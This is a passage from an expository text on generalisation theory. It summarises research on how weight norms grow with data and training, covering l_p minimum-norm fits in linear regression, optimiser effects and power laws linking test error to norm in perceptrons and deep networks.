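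### Normalisation layers and the size of the weights

Normalisation layers are one well-understood cause of the instability. Many modern networks, including ResNet-50, use these layers to rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. If we multiply the weights feeding such a layer by 10, the layer cancels the change and the predictions stay the same. The outgoing weights don't shrink to compensate, so the path norm grows.

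Zhang and Louis studied networks whose predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector. They proved that training with a constant learning rate and constant weight decay gives exactly the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The weights in the second run are larger by a factor that grows exponentially with time, so one can make the path norm arbitrarily large without changing the test error.

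### The elbow and the threshold in linear regression

Optimisers differ in the size of the weights they produce, and they can also tend towards different exact fits. *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) works out how this affects norms in a case simple enough to solve. In this subsection and the next, p is the exponent of a norm, not the width of a network.

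The l_p norm of a list of weights is (Σ|w_j|^p)^(1/p), which is the ordinary length when p = 2. In linear regression with more inputs than examples (d > n) and inputs of equal strength, we can choose the exact fit with the smallest l_p norm, for some p between 1 and 2, instead of the one with the smallest length. Values of p near 1 favour fits that put most of the weight on a few inputs. We can then measure the chosen fit with a possibly different norm, l_r, where r is between 1 and p.

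Zhang and Louis approximate this fit by first multiplying each input's values by the labels and summing the products over the training set. The input's weight is then proportional to this correlation raised to the power 1/(p − 1), with its sign kept. The power is 1 for p = 2 but 10 for p = 1.1, which greatly exaggerates the largest correlations.

An input that really affects the label has a correlation that grows like n. An irrelevant input has a random correlation that grows only like √n. When n is small, the many irrelevant inputs together do most of the work of fitting the labels, and when n is large, the few relevant ones do. The changeover is the elbow. With one relevant input and little noise, balancing the two groups puts it at about

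n = d^(2(p−1)/p).

After the elbow, the weight on the relevant input stays constant. The weight on each irrelevant input shrinks like n^(−1/(2(p−1))), but the theorem assumes that d grows in proportion to n, so there are more and more of them. Their combined l_r norm changes like

n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

When r is below r* = 2(p − 1), the exponent is positive and the norm keeps growing. Above r*, the irrelevant inputs fade and the norm levels off. The next table gives these values for d = 50,000, the size used in their experiments.

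| p | Power applied to the correlations | Elbow, in examples | Threshold r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | about 7 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | about 1,400 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | about 28,000 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 2 |

The l_1.1 norm of the p = 1.5 fit rises and levels off after about 1,400 examples. For the p = 1.9 fit, the same norm keeps growing, first like √n and, after the elbow, like n^0.35. The data are the same in both cases, and only the choice of exact fit differs.

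Their simulations show a clear elbow near 1,400 examples for p = 1.5 and growth like √n throughout for p = 1.9. When they spread the same signal over 50 inputs, the elbow moved to a larger n, as the theory predicts. The simulations don't test growth after the elbow, because no r between 1 and p is below the threshold for p = 1.1 or p = 1.5, and the curves never reach the elbow for p = 1.9. The simulations also keep d fixed, and the formulas then imply that the contribution of the irrelevant inputs shrinks after the elbow for every r.

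Random feature theory uses the minimum-l_2 fit, which is the row of the table without an elbow. The earlier formula for linear regression gives the same growth. When d is much larger than n, N is about (b + σ²)n/d, so √N grows like √n.

### From regression to optimisers

To connect this result to gradient descent, Zhang and Louis used diagonal linear networks, which compute a linear function whose weights are each a product of trainable numbers. Gradient descent tends to find fits with a few large weights when training starts from small values, and approaches the minimum-l_2 fit when it starts from large ones. The starting size therefore acts like a choice of p. Zhang and Louis matched three starting sizes to p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 without using any data, and the networks' norms then behaved as in the regression problem.

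The learning rate also mattered. They trained one network, initialised at small values to match p = 1.1, on a target with a single relevant input. Without label noise, the l_1.1 norm levelled off quickly at every learning rate. With the most label noise, it rose and then approached a plateau at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.1 it kept growing over the whole range of n. They suggest that large steps and noisy gradients push the solution away from sparse fits, as a larger p would.

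Zhang and Louis think something similar may explain the ResNet-50 curves, with the optimiser and learning rate changing the kind of solution that training tends to find. This is an analogy, because nobody knows the effective p of a ResNet-50, and normalisation layers could cause some of the same behaviour. Measuring the path norm after fixing the size of the weights that feed each normalisation layer would help separate the two explanations.

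One measure did track the difficulty of the data in Zhang and Louis's tests of the ResNet-50. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. They estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, which models the random functions that infinitely wide networks compute. When the labels are numbers, the log-probability depends on them only through yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the table of kernel similarities between the training inputs. This is the squared norm of the minimum-norm fit in an infinitely wide random feature model with that kernel. Zhang and Louis work with classes, so their quantity is closely related to N but not identical to it.

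It is stable because it depends only on the architecture and the data, but for the same reason it does not reflect the effects of the optimiser or of learned features.

The growth of the minimum-l_2 norm with n therefore carries over only to training that ends near a minimum-l_2 solution. The regression problem drops the assumptions of such a solution and of fixed n, but keeps those of squared loss and fixed features. Dropping the first two is enough to change whether a norm grows or levels off. The ResNet-50 experiments drop all four assumptions.

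### Test error against a norm that grows during training

The norm also changes within a single training run. *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) plots test error against the norm over the course of training, with one curve for each training set size.

The first model is a perceptron, a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum. A second perceptron with random weights supplies the correct labels, and the inputs are random lists of +1 and −1. Training uses the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. Once the perceptron classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers this loss further, so the norm of the weights keeps growing as training continues.

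Write G for the length of the weights. With a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, D'Amico and colleagues calculated the test error of the best classifier at each fixed G. They then trained ordinary perceptrons, whose G grows freely, and found that the test error followed roughly the same path. The calculated curve runs through three well-known classifiers:

- At very small G, the classifier simply adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is called the Hebb rule.
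- At an intermediate G, its test error matches the lowest that any method could achieve.
- At very large G, it becomes the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. Its test error is somewhat higher.

Test error is therefore a U-shaped function of the norm, as it was when we varied the ridge penalty of a random feature model with p = n.

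### Two power laws

D'Amico and colleagues found two regularities in these curves for large training sets. Let E be the test error and E₀ the test error of the Hebb rule. In the early part of training,

E/E₀ = k₁G^(−γ₁) + q₁,

and this part of the curve is the same for every n. The norm at which the test error is lowest grows with the amount of data:

G_best = k₂n^(γ₂) + q₂.

For the perceptron, the constants q₁ and q₂ are zero, and the theory gives γ₁ = 1/2 and γ₂ = 1. In ordinary training, D'Amico and colleagues measured γ₁ = 0.490 ± 0.0005 and γ₂ = 0.96 ± 0.25.

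The exponents come from how examples contribute to the gradient of the logistic loss. At norm G, only examples within about 1/G of the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute noticeably. The random errors these examples cause shrink as G grows, and the calculation gives a test error proportional to (Gn/d)^(−1/2). The Hebb rule's error is proportional to (n/d)^(−1/2), so the ratio of the first error to the second is proportional to G^(−1/2). The approximation breaks down once G is about as large as n/d, which is why the best norm grows in proportion to n.

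They then repeated the analysis with convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as datasets and spectral complexity as G. The same pattern appeared in all nine combinations of architecture and dataset. If both laws hold and the curves for large n have the same shape, the lowest test error should fall like n^(−γ₁γ₂). The table compares this prediction with the exponent they measured directly.

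| Network and data | γ₁ | γ₂ | Predicted, γ₁γ₂ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.0124 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.0068 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The products match well, but the separate exponents for vision transformers are hard to interpret in terms of capacity. On CIFAR-10, doubling the data would multiply the best spectral complexity by about 350,000. Halving the error in the early part of training would multiply it by about 10^24, if we ignore q₁.

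The product γ₁γ₂ also stays the same if we replace G with its square, which halves γ₁ and doubles γ₂. The match therefore supports spectral complexity only up to a power, which is enough to rank networks but not to determine how much more complex one is than another.

The choice of norm still matters. On CIFAR-10, D'Amico and colleagues tried four other norms, and all gave curves with the same general shape. But with the Euclidean norm of the weights, the predicted exponent was 0.75 for the ResNet, compared with a measured 0.50, and 0.32 for the vision transformer, compared with a measured 0.175. The curves did not line up when plotted against the number of epochs, so the norm is not just a measure of training time.

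Spectral complexity was among the worst measures in the MNIST comparison and in that of Jiang and colleagues, but it is the best one here. The results don't conflict, because D'Amico and colleagues never varied the width or depth of an architecture, the changes that made spectral complexity perform poorly elsewhere. In their experiments, the exponents also depended on the optimiser. For CNNs, switching from Adam to SGD increased γ₁ and reduced γ₂, although their product stayed about the same.

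### Squared loss

Random feature theory assumes squared loss. When D'Amico and colleagues train the perceptron with this loss, the two laws disappear. The norm grows to a certain value and stops, there is no early power law, and the best norm is the same for every n. This is probably because squared loss is lowest when the outputs equal +1 or −1, which fixes the scale of the weights, so making them larger no longer helps.

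I don't think this rules out a connection with the random-feature curve, because the perceptron's inputs all have equal strength. When pattern strengths decay, the scaling law for random feature models has the same structure as the two power laws, even though the loss is squared. If we weaken the ridge penalty of a wide model, the risk at first falls as a power of N that does not depend on n, and the best N grows with n. With the exponents from the main example of Wang and colleagues, the risk falls like N^(−4) and the best N grows like n^0.14. Up to rounding, multiplying these exponents gives the n^(−0.55) that the theory predicts for the lowest risk.

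Weakening a penalty and training for longer both let the weights grow, but they are not the same. The comparison still suggests that the laws disappear from the perceptron because of the combination of squared loss and equal-strength inputs, not squared loss alone. D'Amico and colleagues tested squared loss only on the perceptron, so training their CNNs and ResNets with it would test this directly.

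Their experiments reproduce only the U-shaped curve that a random feature model traces when its width is fixed and its penalty varies. The return along the wide branch cannot appear because the width never changes. Each curve has a fixed n, but the deep networks learn their features, and most points on a curve are networks partway through training, far from any minimum-norm solution.
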